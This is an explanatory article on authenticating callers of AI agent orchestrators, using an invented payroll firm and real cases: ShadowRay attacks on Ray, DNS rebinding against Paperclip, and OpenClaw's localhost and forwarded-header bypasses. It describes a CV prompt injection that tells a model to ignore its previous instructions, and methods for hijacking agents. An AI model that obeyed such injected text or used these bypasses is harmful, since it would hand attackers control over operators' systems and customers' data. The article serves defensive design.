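# Caller authentication and trust boundaries in multi-agent orchestration systems

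## What is an agent orchestrator, and who calls it?

An agent orchestrator is a service that receives tasks and dispatches them to one or more AI agents. An agent is a program built around a language model that can act as well as answer, for example by searching files, running code or changing records in another system. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes systems of this kind, which take in instructions, gather further context from other resources, process the results, may take some action, and return a response.

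The orchestrator sits in front of that process and controls which agent runs, with what instructions and tools. Developers can build one from an open-source framework such as LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen or OpenClaw, the four examined in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). An orchestrator need not contain a language model of its own. In the experimental pipeline from *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026), the supervising component is ordinary code that passes each task to three other components in a fixed order.

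A dispatch request asks the orchestrator to start, configure or instruct an agent, and the party that sends it is the caller. Some callers are people, but many are workloads, meaning running programs as distinct from the people who own them. SPIFFE, a framework for giving programs cryptographic identities, defines a workload as a piece of software deployed in a particular configuration for a single purpose, even if several copies of it run at once. Its examples include a web server, a database and a program that processes items from a queue. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026), an informational draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, uses the shorter definition "software executing for a specific purpose". The distinction between a workload and its owner matters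 in practice because a scheduled job can send a request while the engineer responsible for it is asleep.

### A worked example

Larkfield is an invented company that sells payroll software to small businesses. It runs one orchestrator on its internal network, with two agents behind it. The document agent reads contracts, invoices and manuals in the company's document store and answers questions about them. Its credential gives it read-only access to every customer's files. The deployment agent installs new versions of Larkfield's software on the servers that customers use, and its credential lets it replace anything that runs there.

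Three workloads have a reason to call:

- The customer support application passes customers' questions to the document agent.
- The nightly scheduler asks the document agent, at 2 a.m., for a list of contracts that expire within the month.
- The build system compiles and tests each change that Larkfield's engineers make, and asks the deployment agent to release the changes that pass.

None of these callers holds a credential for the document store or the customer-facing servers. They can access both only by sending requests to the orchestrator.

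A fourth program, the metrics collector, runs on the same network. It charts the memory use and response times that other services send it. It can reach the orchestrator's network address, but its job doesn't involve starting agents.

### One task, from caller to tool

Suppose a customer asks the support application whether their contract lets them add staff mid-year. The customer has logged in, so the application can tie the question to an account. It sends the orchestrator a dispatch request that contains the question and names the document agent, along with a token that Larkfield issued to the application. The orchestrator checks the token and starts the agent, giving it Larkfield's standing instructions for answering contract questions, the customer's question, and a credential for the document store.

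The agent consists of a language model, which takes in text and produces text, and a conventional program around it, which carries out what the text calls for. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, describes how the two interact. The model calls a tool by generating a message addressed to that tool. The tool's response is added to the conversation as a new message, and the model runs again, repeating this process until it generates a message that ends its turn. In this example, the model's first message requests a search for the customer's contract. The agent's program sends the search to the document store with the credential attached, and the store returns the contract. The model then runs again and produces an answer, which returns by the same route as the question.

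| Component | Credentials it holds | What the next component can check |
|---|---|---|
| Support application | The customer's login session; its own token for the orchestrator | The request came with the application's token |
| Orchestrator | The tool credentials of both agents | The orchestrator started this agent |
| Document agent's program | A read credential for the document store | The search came with the document agent's credential |
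| Language model | None | Nothing |
| Document store | None for this task | The answer came from the store |

Companies differ in where they keep tool credentials, and Larkfield could just as well let each agent keep its own permanently. Either way, the agent's credential gives more access than the application's, since the application's token opens only the orchestrator and the agent's opens every customer's files. The customer's identity is also lost at the first step unless Larkfield's engineers pass it along. Without it, the document store receives a search and a valid credential, but can't tell which customer asked, or whether a customer asked at all.

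### Authentication, authorization and tokens

Authentication means establishing who is calling, and authorization means deciding what an identified caller may do. The web's error codes mostly keep the two apart. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies how servers should handle tokens under OAuth, a widely used standard for granting programs access. A server should reply with code 401 if the token is expired, revoked or malformed, and with 403 if the token is valid but has too few permissions for the request. The official label for 401 is "Unauthorized", which confuses people because the usual fault is a failure to authenticate. At Larkfield, a made-up token should produce a 401, while the scheduler's genuine token should produce a 403 if it is attached to a request to deploy software.

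Booth and colleagues describe OAuth as the primary means of authorizing agents' access under the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools and data. In the usual OAuth sequence, a separate authorization server issues a token with the resource owner's approval. The token grants limited permissions for a limited time, which is an hour in Jones and Hardt's sample. In some cases a program can obtain a token using its own credentials, without a person's approval at that moment, which would suit a caller like the nightly scheduler.

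The tokens in that specification are bearer tokens, which any holder can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A valid token shows that Larkfield issued it, but it shows that the build system sent the request only if nobody else has a copy. If the metrics collector obtained a copy, its requests would carry the same proof as the build system's.

The frameworks that Lazer and colleagues examined label the parties in a workflow, for example with agent IDs in AutoGen and thread IDs in LangGraph, but the researchers caution that these labels do not necessarily establish an authenticated identity. A dispatch request with a field that reads "sender: build-system" contains only a claim about who sent it. Authentication means checking that claim, for example with a token or a workload identity, which is a cryptographic identity that a program receives after checks on where and how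 it runs.

Lazer and colleagues define a trust boundary as a point where data, instructions or requests pass between components with different privileges or trust assumptions, so that the receiving component has to assess their authority for itself. Their study considers seven such boundaries, including those between user and model, model and tool, and one agent and another. It does not include the boundary between a calling program and the orchestrator, which every task at Larkfield crosses first.

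### Message roles and prompt injection

Once the orchestrator has accepted a request, the caller's words, the company's instructions and the contents of any documents all reach the model as one conversation. Each message in it has a role, a label that tells the model how much authority the text has. OpenAI uses five:

- **system**, for messages from OpenAI itself
- **developer**, for the company that built the application
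- **user**, for the people who use it
- **assistant**, for the model's own output
- **tool**, for whatever a tool returns

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks developer messages above user messages when instructions conflict, and by default it gives tool results no authority of their own. OpenAI reorganized the document in October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, but the blogger thezvi reads the ranking as fundamentally unchanged in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

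The application always sets a message's role, so the role records where the application's code put the text, not necessarily who wrote it. OpenAI lets developers submit any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including "assistant" messages that no model produced. It also describes the user role as a catch-all for data that developers want to supply, and acknowledges that a model called through its API cannot detect whether there is an end user separate from the developer.

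Larkfield's orchestrator places the text of each dispatch request in a user message. If it accepted a request from the metrics collector, that text would also go in a user message, with the same standing as text from the build system. The orchestrator does not pass on the token that might have distinguished the two.

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is often hidden in material the model was only supposed to read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. David C explains that a language model only predicts the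 next token, a small unit of text, from all the text so far. Roles and similar markings label text as instructions or data, but the model has no built-in mechanism for keeping the two separate.

At Larkfield, an attacker could try the same trick by hiding a sentence in an uploaded contract. An attacker who can send dispatch requests doesn't need to hide anything, because the orchestrator delivers the attacker's text to the model as an instruction.

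### The confused deputy

The problem of borrowed authority is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts a story from about 1977 that Hardy calls nearly true. It took place at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff had also set it to record which language features people used in a file in SYSX named (SYSX)STAT. Ordinary users could not write to that directory, so the staff gave the compiler a special permission, a "home files license", to write files there.

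The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy has trouble finding anyone to blame. The compiler could have rejected all file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have rejected names in SYSX, but the directory did not exist under that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to it. Checking only for (SYSX)BILL would have left every other sensitive file exposed. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became incorrect when the staff granted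 the license.

Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources. It had the permissions of the user who started it, and the license also let it write in SYSX. The compiler was meant to use the license for statistics and the user's permissions for debugging output, but the system gave it no way to specify which to use for a given file. This made it a confused deputy, a privileged component tricked into using its authority for a party that lacks that authority.

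Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use before opening a file. The staff soon found that some applications needed more than two, and that other kinds of permission had nothing to do with files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, references that both identify a resource and authorize the holder to use it. A user would then give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user who wasn't allowed to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

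Larkfield's orchestrator and its agents are in the same position as the compiler. The caller describes what it wants, as the Tymshare user supplied a file name, and the agent uses its own permissions to do it. Safin and colleagues draw the same parallel for chains of agents, in which one with few privileges gathers and summarizes material for another with many. The parallel is inexact because a file name is a short string that a program can compare with a list, whereas an agent receives free text that the model has to interpret. David C argues for this reason that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", and that its flaw cannot be repaired in the way the classical one can.

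### Three questions for every dispatch request

Every dispatch request raises three questions: who sent it, what that sender may ask for, and whose authority the resulting instruction carries. Lazer and colleagues divide the subject in much the same way, into identity, authorization and what they call trust propagation. The last concerns whether the original authority behind a request, and the origin of the information in it, stay distinguishable as both pass between components.

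The orchestrator has to identify who sent a request and separately decide whether that sender should be allowed to make it. If the metrics collector uses a copy of the build system's token to request a deployment, the orchestrator misidentifies the sender and bases every later decision on that mistake. If the scheduler requests a deployment with its own valid token, the orchestrator identifies it correctly but still has to decide whether a program that lists expiring contracts should be releasing software.

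The remaining question can be answered wrongly even when nothing is forged. Suppose a customer logs in to the support application and asks what a rival firm pays under its contract. The application is a genuine caller and is allowed to ask the document agent to read contracts. The agent's credential opens every customer's files, so the document store returns the rival's contract, and the customer gets an answer from a file that Larkfield never gave them permission to read.

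## What does a position on the internal network prove about a caller?

Larkfield's engineers could control access to the orchestrator without issuing tokens by having it accept every request from the company's internal network and refuse all others. This rule relies on network position, meaning where a request comes from. The usual test is whether the sender's address falls within an internal range. Some systems also trust requests from their own machine or a known proxy, and those shortcuts can fail in further ways.

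### The perimeter model

The internal-address rule comes from the perimeter model of security. A firewall separates the company's network from the internet and blocks most connections from outside, while people and programs inside can reach many systems. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), links this arrangement to one of the biggest security problems in federal agencies: an attacker who gets into one internal machine can move on to others with little to stop them.

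According to BeyondCorp's web page *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, Google began replacing the perimeter model in its own offices after Operation Aurora, a sophisticated attack in 2009. Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, gave two reasons for the change. An attacker who breaches the perimeter can reach everything on the privileged internal network relatively easily, and the perimeter becomes harder to enforce as companies adopt mobile devices and cloud services. Google therefore moved its corporate applications to the internet and stopped requiring a privileged network to reach them. A follow-up article by Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, also titled *BeyondCorp*, explains that Google instead bases access decisions on information about the device, its state and its user, and treats both internal and external networks as completely untrusted.

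Rose and colleagues turned this thinking into general principles under the name "zero trust". One tenet is that "network location alone does not imply trust", so a request from inside the company has to meet the same security requirements as a request from anywhere else. Under another tenet, a policy may still consider location as evidence, along with the time of the request, the software on the device and the sender's earlier behavior.

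The reason is where requests are checked. Rose and colleagues call the component that allows or blocks a request a policy enforcement point, and compare it to an airport security checkpoint. Everyone in the boarding area has passed the checkpoint, so they all get the same level of trust, and the checkpoint cannot control what they do next. Larkfield's internal network is like the boarding area. When the metrics collector sends a request to the orchestrator, both are already behind the edge firewall, so the firewall never handles the request. Rose and colleagues recommend moving enforcement closer to each resource to make the trusted area beyond it as small as possible.

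BeyondCorp dealt with employees and their devices, but most of Larkfield's callers are programs. Google later extended the argument to programs under the name BeyondProd. In a blog post quoted by SiliconANGLE, Google's Maya Kaczorowski and Brandon Baker reasoned that if a firewall can't fully protect an office network, it can't fully protect a production network either. According to the summary of the USENIX conference talk *BeyondProd*, trust in a service should depend on its identity and where its code came from, rather than on its address or hostname.

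### What an address rule can tell Larkfield

Suppose all of Larkfield's internal addresses begin with 10.20. The nightly scheduler is at 10.20.4.11 and the metrics collector is at 10.20.4.37. At 2 a.m. the scheduler requests its list of expiring contracts, and the orchestrator accepts the request because the address starts with 10.20. An hour later, an attacker who has taken over the metrics collector asks the deployment agent to install a program on the customers' servers. The collector's address also starts with 10.20, so the orchestrator accepts this request too.

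The engineers could tighten the rule by allowing only the three addresses that need to call. They could go further by giving each agent its own port, a numbered entrance on the orchestrator's machine, and adding a firewall rule that lets only the build system reach the deployment agent's port. Dividing a network into parts and controlling the traffic between them is called segmentation.

| Request | Any internal address | Three listed addresses | Separate port for each agent |
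|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger on the internet requests a deployment | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| The compromised metrics collector requests a deployment | Accepted | Refused | Refused |
| The compromised scheduler requests a deployment | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |
| The compromised build system requests a deployment | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| The support application requests a rival firm's contract for a customer | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

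Each refinement lets fewer parties reach the service and limits the damage one compromised program can do. The finer rules also take more work to maintain, because an address belongs to a machine or container, not to a program. If the scheduler moves to another machine, another workload may inherit its old address and its permission to call. Two programs on the same machine may also share an address.

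No network rule changes the last two rows. A request from the compromised build system does come from the build system's address. A cryptographic workload identity wouldn't reveal the compromise either if the attacker can make the build system use its own credentials. In the rival's contract case, the address identifies the support application's machine, not the customer making the request.

A caller's network position is more useful when the orchestrator checks it together with a credential. If a request carries the build system's token but comes from an unexpected address, such as 10.20.4.37, either the engineers have moved the build system or someone has copied its token. The orchestrator can raise an alarm or refuse the request. If it refuses, an attacker needs both a copy of the token and control of a machine at an expected address.

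### Ray's case for relying on the network

Ray is an example of a widely used system that leaves caller authentication entirely to the network. It is an open-source framework that spreads computing work, such as training and running AI models, across anything from one machine to thousands. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray* reports that Ray originated at the University of California, Berkeley, and has more than 237 million downloads. A group of machines running Ray together is called a cluster. A caller submits a job by sending the cluster a web request that contains a command, and the cluster runs it. Ray dispatches ordinary code rather than instructions to agents, but like Larkfield's orchestrator, its job interface gives anyone who can use it control of machines and credentials that belong to someone else.

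In late 2023, security researchers reported five vulnerabilities in Ray. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, fixed four. The fifth, listed in a public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2023-48022, was that the job interface had no authentication. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argued that this was neither a vulnerability nor a bug.

Anyscale's argument starts from Ray's purpose, which is to run whatever code its users submit. Anyone who can send a request to Ray's dashboard, the web interface for managing a cluster, can already run code by design, so a flaw that lets the same person run code by another route gives them nothing new. Anyscale concluded that the security boundary lies outside the cluster and that operators have to keep untrusted machines from reaching it. The company had considered adding authentication but feared that it would give users a "facade of security"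 and that they would rely on it instead of isolating their clusters. It accepted that reasonable people could disagree, and promised authentication in a later release as an additional layer.

The argument is consistent if everyone who can reach the cluster should be allowed to run anything on it. Anyscale's Emre Saglam (2026) later spelled out this premise in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, writing that every host and service inside the boundary is "in effect, authorized to submit work to the cluster". If Larkfield's metrics collector sat on the same network as a Ray cluster without authentication, it would have as much authority over the cluster as the engineers who built it. Ray also does not limit what a caller can do once inside. Ray's *Security*, a guide for developers and operators, explains that Ray does not distinguish a routine experiment from the installation of malware,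 and does not enforce isolation between jobs. It advises people who need isolation to run separate clusters.

The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), still carries the label "Disputed" along with the vendor's position. The label means that the CVE Program takes no side. The security company Oligo Security found that many scanning tools skip disputed entries, so operators who had exposed a cluster by mistake often got no warning.

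### The ShadowRay campaigns

In March 2024 Oligo Security reported that attackers were using the missing authentication to take over Ray clusters, and named the flaw ShadowRay. Its earliest evidence of an attack dated from September 5, 2023, almost three months before the CVE entry appeared. The researchers found hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many machines. Attackers had mostly installed cryptocurrency miners on the victims' expensive processors. The clusters also held database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and tokens for OpenAI, Stripe and Slack accounts. Many ran with full administrative privileges, so a stranger who could submit a job gained those privileges too.

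Some of the exposure came from deployment templates. Oligo Security found that many published configurations made Ray's dashboard listen on every network interface and forwarded its port, which could open the machine to the internet by default. Ray's own Kubernetes guide encouraged listening on every interface. People who followed these instructions could easily end up without the closed network that Ray's maintainers assumed.

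A second campaign came to light in November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), also from Oligo Security, reports evidence that it may have been running since September 2024. The attackers sent a small job to addresses all over the internet, telling any Ray server that received it to contact a domain they were watching. Contact from a server showed that it was exploitable. The attackers then submitted malicious jobs and used Ray's own scheduling functions to place one on every working machine in the cluster. The cluster distributed their code as it would any user's, so they didn't have to break into each machine separately.

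Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet at more than 200,000, and in one passage at more than 230,000, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. They confirmed only a portion of these servers as vulnerable or compromised, and some were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. Oligo Security also sells protection against such attacks. Even so, the problem persisted after the publicity around the first campaign faded. According to a summary of a conference talk published by OWASP (2026), a nonprofit that works on software security, the second campaign was still active and growing in June.

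These events give some support to both sides. The attackers came from the internet, so a properly isolated cluster would never have received their requests. Lumelsky and Elbaz themselves accept that Ray's design is safe in a trusted environment with no internet exposure. The maintainers' advice was sound, but a great many operators didn't follow it, and Ray had no second check to stop the attackers.

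The campaigns provide less evidence about a caller that is already inside, like Larkfield's compromised metrics collector. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, is a more direct example. In Ray 2.53.0 and earlier, several deletion functions required no authentication by default, so a caller on the same network could delete jobs or shut down running services if the dashboard was reachable. The entry reports no attack that used this weakness.

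### Ray's shared token

Ray gained built-in authentication in version 2.52, released in November 2025. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) wrote that the cluster holds a single token and drops any request that arrives without it. Saglam called the feature "opt-out", meaning on by default, but it shipped switched off, and operators had to set RAY_AUTH_MODE to turn it on.

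The security company VulnCheck treated that default as a vulnerability in its own right and scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10 in *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*. The CVE number it assigned was rejected in less than a week. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*, the report did not identify a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model, and it overlapped with the disputed entry from 2023. The rejection is little evidence of how dangerous the default was, because under a model that trusts everyone on the network, failing to check people who are already on it can't count as a flaw.

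According to Ray's documentation as of mid-November 2026, version 2.59 changed the default by turning authentication on for local clusters, meaning those that a developer starts on a single machine. However, if a developer starts a cluster with `ray start --head` and no token exists yet, Ray logs a warning and runs without authentication. Version 2.61 extends the new default to remote and multi-machine clusters. Before that version, their operators have to turn authentication on themselves.

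Turning on Ray's token authentication keeps out callers without the token, but it doesn't identify individual callers. Every machine in the cluster and every client that connects to it holds the same token, which never expires. With authentication on, Ray's metrics endpoints also require the token, according to the development version of Ray's documentation. If a program like Larkfield's metrics collector fetched those metrics itself, it would therefore need a copy of the token, which would also let it submit jobs. Operators can avoid this with a setting that leaves the metrics open to anyone on the network. But Ray can't use the shared token to distinguish a program that should only read metrics from one that should submit jobs.

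Ray's error codes reflect the same design. Ray's *Token Authentication* specifies code 401 for a missing token and 403 for a wrong one. OAuth reserves 403 for valid tokens with too few permissions, but that case never arises in Ray because its single token permits everything.

### The case for network isolation

Network isolation is still worth having, partly because it is easy to set up. Closing a port to the internet usually takes one firewall rule and no change to any program, whereas Ray's operators have to copy a token to every machine and client before they upgrade to 2.61. Isolation also works against the most common kind of attack, in which someone scans the whole internet for services that respond. Both ShadowRay campaigns depended on finding clusters from outside, through such scans or a similar method. Rose and colleagues criticize the perimeter, but they acknowledge that firewalls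 help block attackers from the internet, and they expect most organizations to combine the old and new approaches for some time.

Isolation also protects against some failures that authentication doesn't. A service has to receive a request before it can check the token, so a flood of worthless requests can overwhelm it even if they all fail the check. Google Cloud's account of BeyondProd recommends keeping a perimeter partly to stop such floods. A firewall can also protect a service whose token-checking code has a bug. Ray's token travels over an unencrypted web connection, so anyone who can watch the traffic can copy it. Operators who use the token on an open network without encryption could end up with the false confidence that Anyscale feared.

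Isolation depends on every network setting staying correct. One forwarded port can expose a service that has no other defense. Red Hat has tried to remove this dependence on individual operators in OpenShift AI 3.0, its platform for AI workloads. The platform automatically applies network isolation, authentication and access controls to every Ray cluster a customer creates. Saglam also came to describe isolation and authentication as complementary.

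### AWS's guidance on trust zones

Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends the same combination for agents. Its *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* recommends sorting agents by risk into public, internal and privileged trust zones. Each zone gets its own private network or firewall rules, and traffic between zones can use only the paths that the work requires. AWS adds that segmentation "alone doesn't verify the caller's identity" and tells customers to pair it with authorization in the application.

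In practice, each agent has a policy that lists the identities allowed to call it. Further conditions can limit callers to agents in the same zone or to particular coordinators, the agents that direct other agents. AWS also recommends a check at the tools, so that an agent can't operate a tool it shouldn't use even if it can reach it. AWS warns against relying on network boundaries alone, because any agent that can reach another one could then give it instructions. It also warns against guarding the agents that face the public while implicitly trusting all the internal ones.

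AWS ranks systems on a five-level scale in a companion page, *Secure multi-agent orchestration*. A flat network, where every agent can reach every other, is at the lowest level, and basic segmentation is at the second. AWS also warns about orchestrators whose permissions let any identity in the account start, stop or modify any workflow. These orchestrators can identify a caller but don't use that identity to restrict what the caller can do.

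AWS suggests that agents accept connections only from coordinators whose "agent cards" match the expected identity and trust level. An agent card is a file that lists an agent's name, abilities and authentication requirements. A card that reads "coordinator" is no better evidence of identity than a dispatch request that reads "sender: build-system", unless the receiving agent also authenticates whoever presents the card. AWS does call for authentication alongside the cards, and that step provides the protection.

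AWS rates the risk of ignoring this advice as high, but it presents the advice as good practice and doesn't measure how many attacks each layer stops. The guidance also shows that segmentation takes ongoing work. AWS's ready-made checks can detect a port left open to the internet, but customers have to write their own check to detect a firewall rule that admits traffic from the wrong internal zone.

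Larkfield could adopt most of this without much trouble. The metrics collector only receives data, so the engineers can let the orchestrator open connections to the collector and block every connection in the other direction. That rule stops a compromised collector from sending dispatch requests directly, whatever tokens it has copied. The scheduler and the build system still need to reach the orchestrator, so the engineers also list the workloads that may call each agent. The support application and the scheduler may call the document agent, and only the build system may call the deployment agent. The orchestrator can apply these lists only if it can reliably tell which workload is calling.

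## Can requests from the same machine or a trusted proxy be taken as genuine?

Larkfield's firewall rules control traffic between machines. They have no effect on a request that starts on the orchestrator's own machine, because it never crosses the network. Programs on the same machine can reach each other through a loopback address. MDN's *Permissions-Policy* reference page defines this as an address accessible only on the local host. The most common one is 127.0.0.1, or localhost, which refers to whichever machine the program using it is running on, whether that is an engineer's laptop or a server.

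A service that listens only on 127.0.0.1 can't receive a connection directly from another computer. Many developers go further and assume that any connection to it comes from the person at the keyboard, which is natural on a laptop with one user. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes how this assumption arose in OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw's command-line tool, Mac app and web dashboard all connect from localhost, so its developers trusted connections from there.

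A loopback connection shows that the program at the other end is running on the same machine, but not where that program got the request. A browser or proxy on that machine can pass a remote stranger's request to a service that expects only local ones.

### How a browser relays a remote page's requests

Most web pages contain JavaScript, which the browser runs on the visitor's machine. If that code sends a request to 127.0.0.1, the browser connects to a service on the same machine. The request comes from a local address, even though the code may have come from a remote website.

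Browsers limit this with the same-origin policy, which stops code from one origin from reading another origin's responses without permission. An origin is a protocol (such as HTTPS), a hostname and a port taken together. Some requests still reach the service, which can act on them even if the page can't read the response. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-26317*, a malicious page could make OpenClaw's browser-control service open tabs or alter cookies in this way. Since version 2026.2.14, OpenClaw has refused requests that change something if their headers show they came from a page on another site.

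The policy is even weaker for WebSockets, connections that stay open so both sides can send messages. Luz (2026), in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, explains that browsers let a page open a WebSocket to a server at another origin without the server's permission. The browser adds an Origin header naming the site the page came from, but the server has to check it.

### Paperclip's local mode and DNS rebinding

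Paperclip is an open-source orchestrator that organizes agents into "companies". It starts each agent through an adapter, and one adapter runs a command chosen by the operator on Paperclip's own machine. As Oasis Security's *Breaking the Paperclip* points out, anyone who can create an agent with that adapter and wake it can therefore run code with Paperclip's privileges.

Paperclip runs in `local_trusted` mode by default. In this mode, it listens on the loopback address, requires no login and gives every request it accepts an administrator's authority. Paperclip's *Deployment Modes* recommends this mode for personal installations and demonstrations, and warns against using it if anyone can reach Paperclip over a network.

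A remote page could use DNS rebinding to get past the protections of both the loopback address and the same-origin policy. DNS translates hostnames into network addresses, and the owner of a hostname chooses its address. When a browser compares two origins, it checks the hostname but not the address. An attacker can therefore serve a page from their own server and then point the same hostname to 127.0.0.1. The page's next request to that hostname goes to the visitor's machine, and the browser lets the page read the response because the hostname hasn't changed.

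In Oasis Security's demonstration, the page used this route to import a company containing an agent with the command adapter. It then woke the agent, and Paperclip ran the command with the developer's privileges. The victim had to open the attacker's page, but the attacker didn't need a password or token because local mode didn't require one. NVD's *CVE-2026-77087* (2026) lists VulnCheck's severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

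Paperclip fixed the flaw in version 0.3.1 by checking the Host header. A browser sets this header to the hostname from the requested URL, and code on the page can't change it. A request that arrives through DNS rebinding therefore carries the attacker's hostname instead of "localhost", and Paperclip now rejects it. The developers also restricted the adapters that an imported company can use.

The hostname check stops the browser attack, but in local mode a request with an acceptable hostname still gets an administrator's authority without a login. Any other program on the machine can write "localhost" in its Host header, just as Paperclip's own tools do. If a Larkfield engineer tested the orchestrator on a laptop in a similar mode with the real deployment credential, any program on the laptop could release software to customers.

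### OpenClaw's exemptions for local connections

OpenClaw's gateway accepts tasks and passes them to the agent and to connected devices. It required local callers to present either a long random token or a password the user chose. Luz found in February 2026 that a web page could still take over the gateway, because the gateway relaxed its other checks for local connections.

The gateway checked the Origin header only if a caller identified itself as the dashboard or the web chat. Code on a malicious page could skip the check by identifying itself as the command-line tool, even though the browser still sent the page's real origin in the header.

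The page then had to guess the password. The gateway normally allowed ten attempts per minute before locking a caller out for five minutes, but it didn't count attempts from loopback addresses. In Luz's lab, code in a browser made more than 300 attempts per second, enough to get through a list of 10,000 passwords in about half a minute. A new device also normally needed the user's approval to connect, but the gateway approved local devices automatically. After a correct guess, the page had an administrator's session and could give the agent instructions, read past conversations and send commands to connected devices.

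A malicious website could take control of a developer's OpenClaw agent only if the gateway used a password, the user opened the page, and the attacker could guess the password in a feasible number of attempts. OpenClaw's own advisory, which appears in OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), calls the problem "serious, but conditional". This is more precise than Oasis Security's announcement that any website could silently take full control. At 300 guesses per second, trying every combination of eight lowercase letters would take about 22 years, so a long random token was safe from guessing. But people often choose passwords that are on the lists attackers use.

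OpenClaw released a patch, version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours of the report. The gateway now checks the origin of direct browser connections regardless of which client they identify as, and counts their failed password attempts even on loopback. It also no longer automatically approves devices for browser clients other than its own dashboard. As the advisory describes them, all three changes concern browsers, so they do little to stop a malicious program already on the machine.

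Browser makers have started to address the problem. Chrome 142, released in October 2025, began prompting users for permission before a public page could send ordinary web requests to a local address. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) describes a plan to extend the prompt to WebSockets in version 147, and Visualware, which makes network-testing software, confirms that this took effect in April 2026. The plan excluded Android WebView, which displays web pages inside Android apps. Firefox's prompt covered WebSockets, but in February it was on by default only for people using the strictest tracking protection. Safari had no prompt but blocked unencrypted WebSockets from secure pages.

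In the master's thesis *Local Network Access Standard*, van Ieperen (2026) found that these prompts effectively mitigate traditional DNS rebinding but protect less well against some other attackers. Their protection also depends on the user's answer, and users sometimes have good reason to accept. WICG's *Local Network Access*, the draft standard behind the prompts, gives the example of an employer's sign-in page that needs to contact an authentication app on an employee's device. The developers of a local service can't know which browser its users have or how they will answer, so the service still needs its own checks.

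### Outside traffic that looks local

A reverse proxy receives requests from outside and forwards them to a service behind it. Operators use one, for example, to handle encryption or logins. If the proxy runs on the same machine as the service, it usually connects over loopback, and every request from the internet then seems to come from 127.0.0.1.

In January 2026, OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, had a gateway that treated proxied connections as local and trusted them automatically, according to *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026). The gateway also required no credential unless the operator had set one. *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks* (Constantinescu, 2026) reported that an investigation had found hundreds of control panels exposed to the internet. Some revealed API keys and private conversations, and a few reportedly let strangers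 run commands on the machine.

The developers changed both behaviors on January 26. The gateway began to require a token or password by default. It also began to check for forwarding headers, which proxies add to describe the original request (X-Forwarded-For, for example, records the original client's address). If a connection had these headers but didn't come from a proxy on the operator's list, the gateway no longer treated it as local.

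Fogel and Cohen set up a honeypot that imitated a gateway and received the first probes within minutes. Some attackers asked for an old version of the connection protocol, apparently to find unpatched gateways. The honeypot couldn't measure how many they found.

The same assumption remained elsewhere in OpenClaw's code. An optional plugin for the messaging service BlueBubbles received messages at a password-protected web address, but it didn't require the password for connections from loopback. According to OSV's *GHSA-xc7w-v5x6-cc87* (2026), anyone who could reach that address through a proxy could therefore insert their own messages. Version 2026.2.12 removed the exception.

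Forwarding headers can also be false. A client can put a false address in the X-Forwarded-For header, and the address stays there if the proxy adds to the header instead of replacing it. OSV's *CVE-2026-35656* (2026) describes how remote attackers could use such headers to pass as loopback clients and avoid some of OpenClaw's authentication and its rate limits. Version 2026.3.22 fixed the flaw.

OSV's *CVE-2026-53817* (2026) describes a related flaw that let attackers with network access make their connection appear local while pairing a device. They could turn temporary access into an administrator's token that remained valid even after the operator changed the other credentials. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53817* explains that since version 2026.5.22, any forwarding header on a loopback connection rules out automatic approval, and the operator has to review the request. This is a safer way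 to use the header, because an attacker who forges one only triggers a review. The check can still miss outside traffic from a proxy that adds no forwarding headers.

### A local program that poses as the proxy

OpenClaw also has a trusted-proxy mode, in which a proxy logs the user in and writes the user's name in an identity header, such as X-Forwarded-User. The gateway accepts the name if the request comes from an address on the operator's list of trusted proxies.

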